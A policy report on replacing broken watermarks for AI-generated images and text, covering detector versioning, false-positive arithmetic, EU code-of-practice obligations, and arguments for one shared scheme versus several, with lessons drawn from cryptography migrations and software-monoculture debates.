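The detectors have to change before the encoders do. If Google switched to a new encoder first, old detectors would probably report newly made AI pictures as unmarked. The US government faces a related problem with encryption. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) explains that a system with the new cryptography can't set up an encrypted connection with one that hasn't switched. Many systems then refuse to send any data, so somebody soon notices. A watermark failure is harder to notice, because "not detected" is also the normal result for most files.

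How long a replacement takes depends on the kind of detector. The European code lets companies offer an online service, a program that people download, or a public specification from which anyone can build a detector. An owner can update an online service in one place, but every downloaded copy would need its own update, and an outdated copy would miss new marks and still accept forged old ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) favour detectors that run on people's own devices once standards exist, because they are better for privacy and work offline, but this would make a future replacement slower.

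Next, the owner has to replace the encoders, which requires finding them all first. OMB's plan for replacing the government's old cryptography starts with an inventory. Automated searches don't find every use, so agencies also have to make a manual count each year. An AI company's inventory would include its apps, API, older models, cloud partners and any devices that mark content themselves.

If partners send their pictures to Google for marking, Google can switch every partner at once. If they run the encoder in their own data centres, each has to install and test the new version. If the encoder is on a phone, the owner has to install an update. Some new content will carry the old mark until every encoder uses the new version.

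At the recent rate of about 570 million images and videos a day, a switch spread evenly over 30 days would add some 8.6 billion items with the old mark. That is less than a twentieth of the 180 billion already in circulation, so the delay barely changes the size of the old stock. A quick switch is still valuable because it makes old marks on new images suspicious. If every partner has moved by the end of 2027, an old-version mark on a photograph of an event in 2028 means that somebody either forged it or used outdated software. If a few partners are still using the old encoder, that clue is much weaker.

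Partners can't leave legal compliance to Google. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company may use someone else's marking system, but it must be able to show that its own output complies.

### Old and new detectors side by side

Gowal and colleagues expect several versions of a mark to be in use at once, even if nobody ever breaks one, because the mark will improve. They name extra computing and more complicated decisions among the consequences. If one detector network needed a hundredth of a second of processor time per picture (an assumption, not a published figure), a platform that checked a billion pictures a day would need about 116 processors running constantly for each version. The platform would have to keep running the old detectors for as long as it wanted to find old marks.

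Each extra key or version that a detector tests for adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose each test wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of unmarked items. With ten independent tests, the chance that all ten are right about an unmarked item is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0 per cent, so the other 1.0 per cent of unmarked items are wrongly flagged at least once. In a million unmarked items, that is about 10,000 wrongly flagged, compared with 1,000 for a single test.

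| Keys or versions tested | Unmarked items flagged | Wrong flags per million | Rate per test that brings the total back to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 120 | 11.3% | 113,000 | 0.0008% |

The last row shows a company that changed its key every month for ten years and still tested for all of them. Changing keys often limits how much someone can forge with one stolen key, but it adds to the number of keys to test for.

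The effect on users depends on how much marked content there is. If there are 10,000 marked items among the million unmarked ones and the detector finds 99 per cent of the marked items, 91 per cent of its positive results are correct with one test, but only about half are correct with ten tests.

To undo the damage, the owner can make each of the ten tests about ten times stricter, so that each flags only 0.01 per cent of unmarked items. The detector then misses more marked content. The simplified text watermark from the start of this report, which raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.55, shows how much more:

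| Length of text | Marks found at 0.1% per test | Marks found at 0.01% per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 53% | 29% |
| 2,000 tokens | 92% | 77% |
| 4,000 tokens | 99.9% | 99.5% |

A stricter test hardly affects long texts, but short ones lose much of their protection. The same should hold for pictures, where clean copies would still pass easily and copies that people had cropped, compressed and filtered would fail more often.

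A stricter test also needs more data. Google's developers favour a method that compares an item's score with the scores of n unmarked items. If m of those score at least as high, the item gets the value (m + 1)/(n + 1), and the detector reports a mark only if that value is at or below the chosen rate. The lowest possible value is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 unmarked items, and 0.01 per cent at least 9,999. At those minimum sizes, a single unusual picture would set the cut-off, so in practice the owner would want many more.

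Running ten detectors produces ten times as many false positives as running one only if each detector wrongly flags different items. If the same unusual pictures confuse every version, the total stays closer to 0.1 per cent. The scheme's owner can measure the overlap by running all ten detectors on the same sample of unmarked items, then use the combined results to set cut-offs that are no stricter than necessary. The owner can also let the detector answer "uncertain" for scores in the middle, as Google's published text detector does.

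The same arithmetic applies to a service that covers many companies. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, proposes a central verifier that would first look for a signed label and, if it found none, send the text to each participating company's detector. If ten detectors each flagged 1 per cent of unmarked texts, the rate at which OpenAI tested its own, the verifier would flag 9.6 per cent of unmarked texts. Someone has to set a limit on false flags for the whole service, because the combined rate can be too high even when each company meets its own target.

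A signpost, the publicly readable second mark that the European code allows, would reduce the number of tests. If it named both the company and the version, the checking program would need to run only one test. Content that had lost its signpost would still have to go through every test or be reported as "not detected".

### What becomes of old content

If the break allows only removal, the owner can leave the old detector on and add a note that a missing mark means little.

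After a forgery break, the better course is for the owner to report the old version of the mark separately, with a warning that others can now forge it. A newsroom with other evidence can then use the result as a lead. Continuing to report the old mark as proof would let forgers discredit genuine photographs. If the owner stopped reporting it, every AI picture made before the change would test as unmarked, and anybody could pass one off as a photograph.

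The owner could also add the new mark to pictures it still stores in its customers' accounts, but not to the copies on social networks and people's phones, which are the ones fact-checkers see.

### What remains in the meantime

Signed labels still work when a watermark fails, as long as the file still has its label, but many labels may soon need new signature methods.

For pictures, the European code requires at least two layers of marking, a signed label and a watermark, while no single technique is good enough alone. Plain text can't carry a label, so the code accepts a watermark alone, which leaves no second layer if the watermark is broken. For text, the code also suggests optional logging, which means keeping a copy of what the model wrote and searching it later. Another option is software that looks for signs of AI in unmarked content, but the experts who drafted the code did not consider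 it mature enough to meet the legal standard.

Stored fingerprints can partly substitute for a broken watermark on pictures, whether attackers have removed the watermark or forged it. Google's developers explored combining the two techniques because watermark detection tends to miss images it should catch, while similarity search tends to return false matches.

Gowal and colleagues point out that a company would have to delete old fingerprints to limit storage costs and false matches. If two unrelated pictures matched by accident once in a trillion comparisons, 1.7 per cent of unrelated pictures would match at least one of the 17 billion fingerprints that Google and its partners would collect in 30 days. With fingerprints of all 180 billion marked items, the figure would be about 16 per cent.

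Deleting old entries makes a database less useful after a break. If investigators discover in September that somebody has been forging marks since March, a database that keeps entries for 30 days will have none from the spring or early summer. A company also can't build the database after the break, because it no longer has most of the pictures.

Privacy rules limit it further. Under the code, a company that keeps fingerprints or logs must let users control what it stores and for how long, and must delete the data once it has served its purpose. These protections are sensible, but people who plan to deceive others have the most reason to opt out.

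### What it costs

No company appears to have published how much it would cost to replace an AI watermark or how long it would take. The best-known public figure for replacing a security method is for a far larger project. In 2024, the US government estimated that moving its priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars.

OMB presents that sum as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate with high uncertainty. It excludes state governments, private companies and national security systems, for which the defence and intelligence agencies make their own estimates. Agencies have to revise their figures every year. The estimate also assumes a 2035 deadline, but the government has since shortened the schedule for its most important systems. OMB's director explained how agencies should carry out the faster move in *Execution of the Migration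 to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026).

Spread evenly over the 11 years, $7.1 billion comes to about $650 million a year. That figure can't be used to estimate the cost of a new watermark. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that a large part of the money would replace equipment that can't run the new methods, and The Stack reports that most of it would. An AI company that marks content on its own servers has little equipment of that kind. Its main expenses would be training and testing, its partners' engineering time, and years of running the old detector.

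OMB's reasons for the slow pace apply more widely than its figure. Some hardware and software doesn't allow its cryptography to be changed, and one system that can't move may hold back others that depend on it. Agencies therefore have to identify such systems early. OMB also encourages them to test the new methods in live systems alongside the old ones. A watermark owner could similarly run a new detector privately for a few weeks and compare its results with the old one's before showing the new results to the public.

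NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (final version, December 2025) describes a typical change of algorithm as costly, slow and disruptive. Crypto agility is the ability to replace the algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructures while maintaining security and ongoing operations. For a watermark, this would mean preparing three things before any break: software that loads its key or encoder as a separate part, detectors that accept several versions from the start, and a reserve encoder that has already passed its tests. The reserve encoder is the most expensive of the three, but the only one that shortens the slowest step. It should differ in design from the encoder it would replace, as SHA-3 does from SHA-2.

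### What European law requires

The European code covers security, updating and shared detection, and companies that sign it agree to the following:

- **Security:** They test their marks against attempts to copy, remove or alter them, as well as against everyday editing. The code also encourages them to revise their assessment of threats frequently, but doesn't oblige them to.
- **Updating:** They test before launch and regularly afterwards, and they correct "substantiated" shortcomings, whether their own staff or outsiders find them. The code sets no deadline for the correction.
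- **Shared detection:** They publish how others can connect to their detectors, which they have to link by February 2027. As technical standards appear, they adopt them.
- **Retirement:** They keep a detector running until they have a replacement that also finds old marks. A company that stops without a replacement, for example because it closes, hands its detector to the authorities, so the public would lose access to it.

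The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission confirmed the code as adequate in July 2026, so regulators will mainly check whether signatories keep these commitments. The Commission's AI Office is to review the code at least every two years. That is slow if a mark fails between reviews, but companies can repair their own marks without waiting for a review.

Nothing in the code's rules for AI companies or the guidelines' chapters on marking and enforcement requires a company that knows its mark is broken to announce it, sets a deadline for replacing the mark, or settles whether the company may keep applying it in the meantime. The only grace period was for systems already on the market in August 2026, and it ended on 2 December.

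Companies still have a general duty to adapt their marks and detectors "in a timely and proportionate manner" as technology develops, but the guidelines don't oblige them to use a technique that is not yet developed or available. A company whose image watermark was broken could argue, if no better one existed, that it was already doing all that was technically feasible, especially if it still attached signed labels. That argument would weaken over time once a better mark came on the market.

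A company would breach the code's rule on retirement if it switched off a broken detector before a replacement was ready, even if the detector's answers had become misleading. It could comply by leaving the detector on and adding a warning, since the code also requires results that ordinary people can understand and that name the technique behind them. Nobody has tested this reading. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

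Anyone who believes a company is breaking the rules can complain to the authorities, so a photographer whose picture is wrongly flagged can turn to them as well as to the detector's owner. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. In setting a fine, the authorities consider how long the breach lasted, whether it was deliberate or negligent, and how well the company cooperated. A company that reported a break in its scheme at once and could show it was working on a replacement would be in a much better position than one that said nothing until a journalist found the break.

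## One scheme or several: the arguments

A company that has to withdraw a broken watermark would recover faster if a second, unrelated one were already in service. But running several schemes costs more than running one and gives outsiders more marks to probe for a weakness. Security experts have argued over a similar choice since 2003, when seven of them warned that the world relied too heavily on Microsoft Windows.

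### The warning about monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called this reliance on Windows a monoculture, because one flaw in it could affect nearly everybody. In 2002 Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, were spreading quickly through these nearly identical machines. One of them, Slammer, struck in January 2003 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, because many owners had not installed the fix.

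Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversification. Redundancy means keeping a spare of the same kind. It works well against random faults but is little use against a shared flaw, because an attack that defeats the original also defeats the spare. Protecting against a shared flaw takes diversification, which means having something of a different kind, as a farmer plants more than one crop. If Google runs its detector on a thousand servers, the service can survive the loss of several, but a weakness in the mark affects them all.

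They wanted governments to keep any one operating system on fewer than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government, and to require common standards so that different systems could work together. The trade association that published their paper had warned about Microsoft during the American antitrust case, but it described the paper's views as the authors' own.

The comparison with worms is limited because nothing spreads from one watermarked picture to the next. Geer and colleagues also considered unique, indispensable systems, such as the computers behind an emergency telephone line. They thought advanced societies could protect these by concentrating people and money on them, and mostly had. An image encoder that stays on Google's own servers is a target of this kind, so their reasoning gives some support to guarding one scheme well. Copies of the encoder on millions of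 phones would be much harder to guard.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later found flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he points out that computers with the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Watermarks have little of this protection. If OpenAI and Nvidia use the same encoder, someone who can remove the mark from one company's pictures can try the same technique on the other's, with no firewall in the way.

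He also thinks people underestimate the drawbacks of using several systems. Running two systems takes more expertise than running one, and a single system that experts have secured is safer than two run by people with less expertise. This argument is stronger for image watermarks, because few people know how to design them.

His remaining objection is that two or three varieties are hardly better than one, whereas potato growers in South America had hundreds. Bradner (2004), a columnist, made a similar point about suppliers. With ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one would put only about a tenth of an organisation at risk, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three, and called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant". This is less persuasive for watermarks, because a flaw in OpenAI's text mark would leave Anthropic's working, so even a second method protects everyone who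 relies on it.

A widely used scheme is also a more attractive target. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra attacks that a common product suffers, partly for this reason. A way to defeat SynthID would be worth far more to an attacker than a way to defeat a small company's mark. But fewer researchers look for and report faults in the small company's mark, so its owner may wrongly take the lack of reports as a sign that it is strong.

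### What one bad update did in July 2024

The best-measured recent failure of a shared component was an accident at CrowdStrike, an American security company whose program watches computers for signs of attack. Early on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers' Windows computers a small configuration file that made the program read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them one at a time.

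Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike failure crashed 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1 per cent of those running Windows. Parametrix, an insurance company, put the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The 50 per cent limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would not have prevented this, because CrowdStrike's share was far below it. The losses were large because its customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Likewise, the failure of a detector used by only a few thousand newsrooms and courts could do damage out of proportion to its share of all checks.

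Schneier's point about differences between networks held up. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large US airlines recovered sooner from the same fault.

A hospital with two different security programs, each on half of its computers, would have kept half of them running after the bad update. It would also have faced bad updates from two suppliers. Over many years it might lose as much computer time as before, but it would be much less likely to lose every computer at once. Companies that use separate watermark keys make the same tradeoff.

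CrowdStrike chose the cheaper remedy of releasing such files in stages and giving customers more control over when they install them, so a fault should appear on a few machines before it reaches the rest. Google could introduce a new encoder the same way, beginning with one partner. Staged releases catch the supplier's own mistakes, but they don't help if an attacker finds a flaw in a version that everyone already uses.

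### When one scheme is the lesser risk

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers, and its information office asked for a workshop on the dangers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University reported on the workshop. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) separates three kinds of attack because uniformity affects each differently. The last column of the table applies these three kinds to watermarks.

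| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software | Nearest equivalent for watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes by the people who set up a computer | Helps, because experts can set up one version carefully | A sample key left in service, or a badly chosen cut-off |
| Technology | Design or programming errors in the software | Hurts, because one error is present everywhere | A weakness in a shared method or encoder |
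| Trust | One computer's trust in others on its network | Helps, because a mixed network offers more ways in | A joint checking service that gives every company's mark equal weight |

The participants believed that configuration mistakes caused most of the weaknesses of the time, though they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead. They also predicted that attackers would turn to flaws in the software itself once the easy mistakes were gone, so they recommended adding diversity automatically. Windows Vista already did this by placing parts of the system at random locations in memory, so that an attack written for one computer would probably just crash another. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

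The failures of trusted key holders fit their view of configuration mistakes. A weak administrator password let intruders reach all of DigiNotar's servers, computer makers shipped a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and Microsoft kept a signing key for years after it should have retired it. None of these failures involved a flaw in the underlying mathematics. If ten small companies each ran their own watermark, such mistakes could happen at any of the ten, and each company would probably have fewer specialists to catch them.

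Secret keys give text watermarks the kind of automated diversity that Birman and Schneider had in mind. Google and Anthropic run the same method, but neither can use its own key to read or write the other's mark. Image networks have no equally easy way to get this diversity. Google could retrain the same design from a different random start and get a different encoder, but outsiders can't tell how much a weakness in the first would carry over to the second. The workshop had the same difficulty with software and complained that there was no good way to measure diversity.

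#### More experts on fewer schemes

A common scheme also lets experts concentrate on one design, but only if they can inspect it. They can inspect SynthID-Text because Google published its method and code. The image networks are private, so only Google's staff, and perhaps its partners' staff, can study them from inside. If those networks became the world's common scheme, the number of attackers would grow faster than the number of independent reviewers.

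#### Small companies

A small developer can already watermark text well with little effort. Google provides a production-grade version of SynthID-Text in the Transformers library, and the developer needs only to choose and protect a private key.

Marking images is harder for a small company, which can ask to become one of Google's partners, train its own networks or adopt a published system. The published systems from Meta and Adobe that Gesny and Giboulot examined use no secret key, so a company that adopted one unchanged could not show that a mark was its own. A company that built a new mark without specialists could easily end up with something worse. The best argument for a common image scheme is that the companies least able to design a mark would not have to.

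#### One detector for the public

One detector is also simpler for the public than ten, though it leaves people without a second opinion. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse what happens when many employers or lenders screen applicants with the same algorithm. They find that the group's decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than any member's alternative. Part of the reason is that an applicant whom the algorithm wrongly rejects is rejected by every member.

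If Google's detector wrongly flagged a photograph, every newsroom would get the same wrong answer. Adding other companies' schemes would not give newsrooms another way to check for Google's mark, because reading it requires Google's secrets.

### How weak options lower everyone's security

Encrypted web connections show a risk of letting a service accept many schemes. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the ciphers it supports, and the site chooses one. This lets old and new software work together and makes it easier to introduce a better cipher. But the browser and site can also end up using a weak cipher if both still accept it, and several attacks have caused this by tampering with the opening messages.

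In the 1990s, US export rules led software makers to include deliberately weak encryption for foreign customers. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but much of the weak encryption stayed in the software. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker force some connections to use it. About a third of secure websites still accepted the weak encryption. Logjam, disclosed two months later, exploited a different method of agreeing on keys and affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular sites. Most of the sites and browsers involved also supported strong encryption, but that did not protect them while they still accepted the weak kind.

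The harm could even reach people who never used the old option. In 2016, researchers found that a server that still supported a 1995 version of the protocol could expose visitors using newer versions if the old and new versions shared a key.

Engineers disagree about the remedy. WireGuard, a program for private network connections, offers a single set of ciphers, so nobody can push its users towards a weaker one, but if a cipher in the set fails, everyone has to update. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the web's encryption protocol, still lets the browser and website negotiate but cuts the choice to five combinations. It also requires the website to sign the opening exchange, so that the browser can detect tampering.

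A forger can choose which content mark to forge. Suppose a checking service accepts ten companies' marks and returns only the result "AI-made". Somebody who wants to discredit a genuine photograph needs to forge only one of the marks, and will pick the easiest. If each mark independently has a 2 per cent chance of being broken each year, the chance that at least one of the ten is broken in a given year is 18 per cent.

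The service can reduce this danger by naming the company and mark behind each result, so that a newsroom can discount a mark with a known weakness. It can also set a minimum standard and drop marks that fall below it, as browser makers dropped DigiNotar's certificates.

Removal leaves the service with fewer options. A person who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph can choose the generator with the weakest mark, or one that adds none. If every participating company adopted one strong mark, that person could no longer choose a weakly marked generator but could still use an unmarked one. So a common scheme does more against forgery than against removal.

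### Do separately built schemes fail separately?

The argument for several methods assumes that a flaw in one probably won't be present in the others. Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption with N-version programming, an idea from 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and all the versions run at once. If one of three gives a wrong answer, the other two outvote it.

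Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported in January 1986 the full results of an experiment that tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar readings to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

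Six of the programs never failed, and the rest gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 125 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that some critics had misstated what they did. Their finding also left room for diversity to help. In a later analysis of the same programs, groups of three that voted failed, on average, about 19 times less often than single programs, which is a real gain but far less than independence would have given.

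N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because AI has made programs much cheaper to write. Versions from the same AI model may well share more mistakes than the students' versions did.

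Watermarks built from similar neural networks probably share weaknesses. Two companies may train on similar pictures, simulate the same kinds of editing and aim for marks that are equally hard to see. Some pictures are also harder for any system to watermark. A plain blue sky has fewer places to hide a mark than a crowded street.

Since 2013 researchers have found that a picture altered to mislead one image classifier, a network that labels what a picture shows, often misleads others that were trained separately. Detectors are a different kind of network, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to take seriously the warning by Gowal and colleagues that publishing one watermark model can endanger similar private ones.

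The figures for Google's own system give some idea of what is at stake. Its detector missed 1.94 per cent of marks after several everyday alterations at full strength. Suppose that a company put a second mark, with the same miss rate, into each picture:

| How the two marks fail | Pictures in which both marks are lost |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.04% |
| Together ten times as often as chance, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment | 0.4% |
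| Always on the same pictures | 1.94% |

In the middle case, two marks would still be about five times as good as one. The calculation covers only ordinary editing, and it leaves out the extra false positives from a second test and any interference between the marks. An attacker would deliberately target both marks, and the chance of success would depend on how much the two have in common, which can't be determined from the miss rates.

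Nobody appears to have published this test for the marks now in use, although it would be simple. A laboratory could mark the same pictures with two companies' systems, edit them identically and count how often both detectors fail. The count would also provide the kind of diversity measure that the Air Force workshop found lacking.

### Keys, methods and layers

Companies can use different keys, different methods or different layers of evidence attached to content. Each kind of variation protects against different failures, and the costs differ widely.

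Separate keys limit a leak to one company with almost no drawback, and all the companies still benefit from research on the common method. There seems to be no good reason to share a key for text. For pictures, separate keys would help much less if the companies still shared one secret network.

Using separate methods protects against a design flaw in any one of them, but each needs its own designers, tests and detector. The protection depends on how different the methods are and whether the second is as good as the first. Two or three methods that many experts have studied therefore look safer than a dozen that almost nobody has. For pictures, where training is expensive, keeping a tested backup method in reserve would provide some of the protection without running two detectors all the time.

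Schemes differ the most when they work at different layers. A signed label is hard to forge but easy to lose, while a watermark usually survives copying but can be forged if its secrets leak. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 may affect signatures but not hidden watermarks, so one discovery won't necessarily defeat both.

Puccetti finds a similar pattern in text marks. Techniques that survive heavy editing can be forged, because someone can change what a marked text says without losing the mark, making the new words look like the AI company's. Techniques that are hard to forge tend to be easy to strip. No single technique meets every requirement of the AI Act, so Puccetti recommends a watermark plus metadata for general-purpose chatbots, possibly supported by logs and other detection software. For sensitive material such as medical documents, Puccetti recommends metadata.

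Puccetti also acknowledges that combining the two leaves a gap, because people can discard the label and then alter the text. Much depends on what a checker reports when the layers disagree:

| Rule for reporting "AI-made" | To hide that a picture is AI-made, someone has to | To make a photograph test as AI-made, someone has to |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | Remove both layers | Forge one layer |
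| Both layers must be present | Remove one layer | Forge both layers |

Neither rule protects against both removal and forgery. If the watermark is easy to forge, the first rule would let an attacker get a real photograph flagged as AI-generated. Under the second, an ordinary screenshot would be enough to hide an AI picture, since it discards the label. A checker that reports each layer separately lets a journalist weigh any disagreement between them, but a social network that automatically flags millions of posts has to choose a rule.

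The company's stored record, a third layer, can help to settle such cases until the company deletes it.

Layers are also less independent if one company supplies several of them. Google runs SynthID and its detector, signs its own labels and operates the authorities that certify its phones. A serious break-in at Google could damage more than one kind of evidence at once, even though the techniques are unrelated.

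### Why text split and pictures did not

Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all had to meet the same European rule for text, yet only Anthropic adopted Google's method. In explaining their choices, the companies emphasise quality and performance more than avoiding a shared failure.

Anthropic stresses that readers can't tell marked text from unmarked text. It cites its own internal tests and two Google DeepMind experiments, the comparison of thumbs-up ratings in Gemini and a controlled study in which people compared answers side by side. A practical advantage of a common method is that Anthropic could also rely on a competitor's published experiments.

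OpenAI and Mistral each rely on their own tests, in which their methods did at least as well as Google's. Rijo reports that OpenAI is marking ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, to leave "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", and is keeping its detector off the public web because of missed marks and false positives.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for pictures and adopted Google's SynthID watermark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* says this was the first time a major rival had put Google's mark into its output. OpenAI describes SynthID as a durable second layer alongside its signed labels and says, "No single provenance technique is enough on its own."

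Cost probably explains much of the difference. A text mark needs no trained network of its own, so a company with good researchers can develop one far more cheaply than an image mark. If so, companies will develop separate schemes where doing so is cheap, which may not be where a shared failure would do the most harm.

Having more than one scheme for text does provide some protection. If researchers found a serious flaw in the knockout tournament behind SynthID-Text, Google and Anthropic would both have to respond, while OpenAI's mark might be unaffected. OpenAI's plan to release textGrain as open source could also give small developers a second well-studied method. The drawback is that people with a suspicious text of unknown origin would have to ask several companies about it.

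### Common checks for different marks

The European code of practice lets companies use different watermarks but requires them to connect their detectors by February 2027. Freshfields, a law firm, describes the aim as letting people verify content without running each provider's detector in turn, as IPTC, the news industry's standards body, says they must do now. For signed labels, existing standards already let one program read labels from any company.

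This is close to what Geer and colleagues proposed in 2003, which was a limit on any one operating system's share, along with standards to connect the different systems. The European code has no equivalent limit, so nothing in it stops one watermark from becoming dominant.

Puccetti concludes that no text-marking technique can work across companies unless providers agree with one another and with the authorities. The study describes an alternative to one central verifier, in which several trusted organisations each run their own, and this requires less standardisation. A fault at one would leave the others working, but more organisations would handle the texts people submit.

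According to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*, the first draft also encouraged collaboration on shared forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI in the content itself. OpenAI has said it wants to support checks across platforms.

A shared connection brings back some of the original risk. The Air Force workshop regarded every successful standard as a kind of monoculture, because attackers study what everyone uses, and randomising the software behind a badly designed interface doesn't fix the interface. But schemes that share only a connection for forwarding files and returning answers have much less in common than schemes that share a key or an encoder.

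The European options deal with how to connect detectors. As Freshfields describes them, they include no procedure for dropping a company whose mark has become easy to forge, the way browser makers dropped failed certificate authorities.
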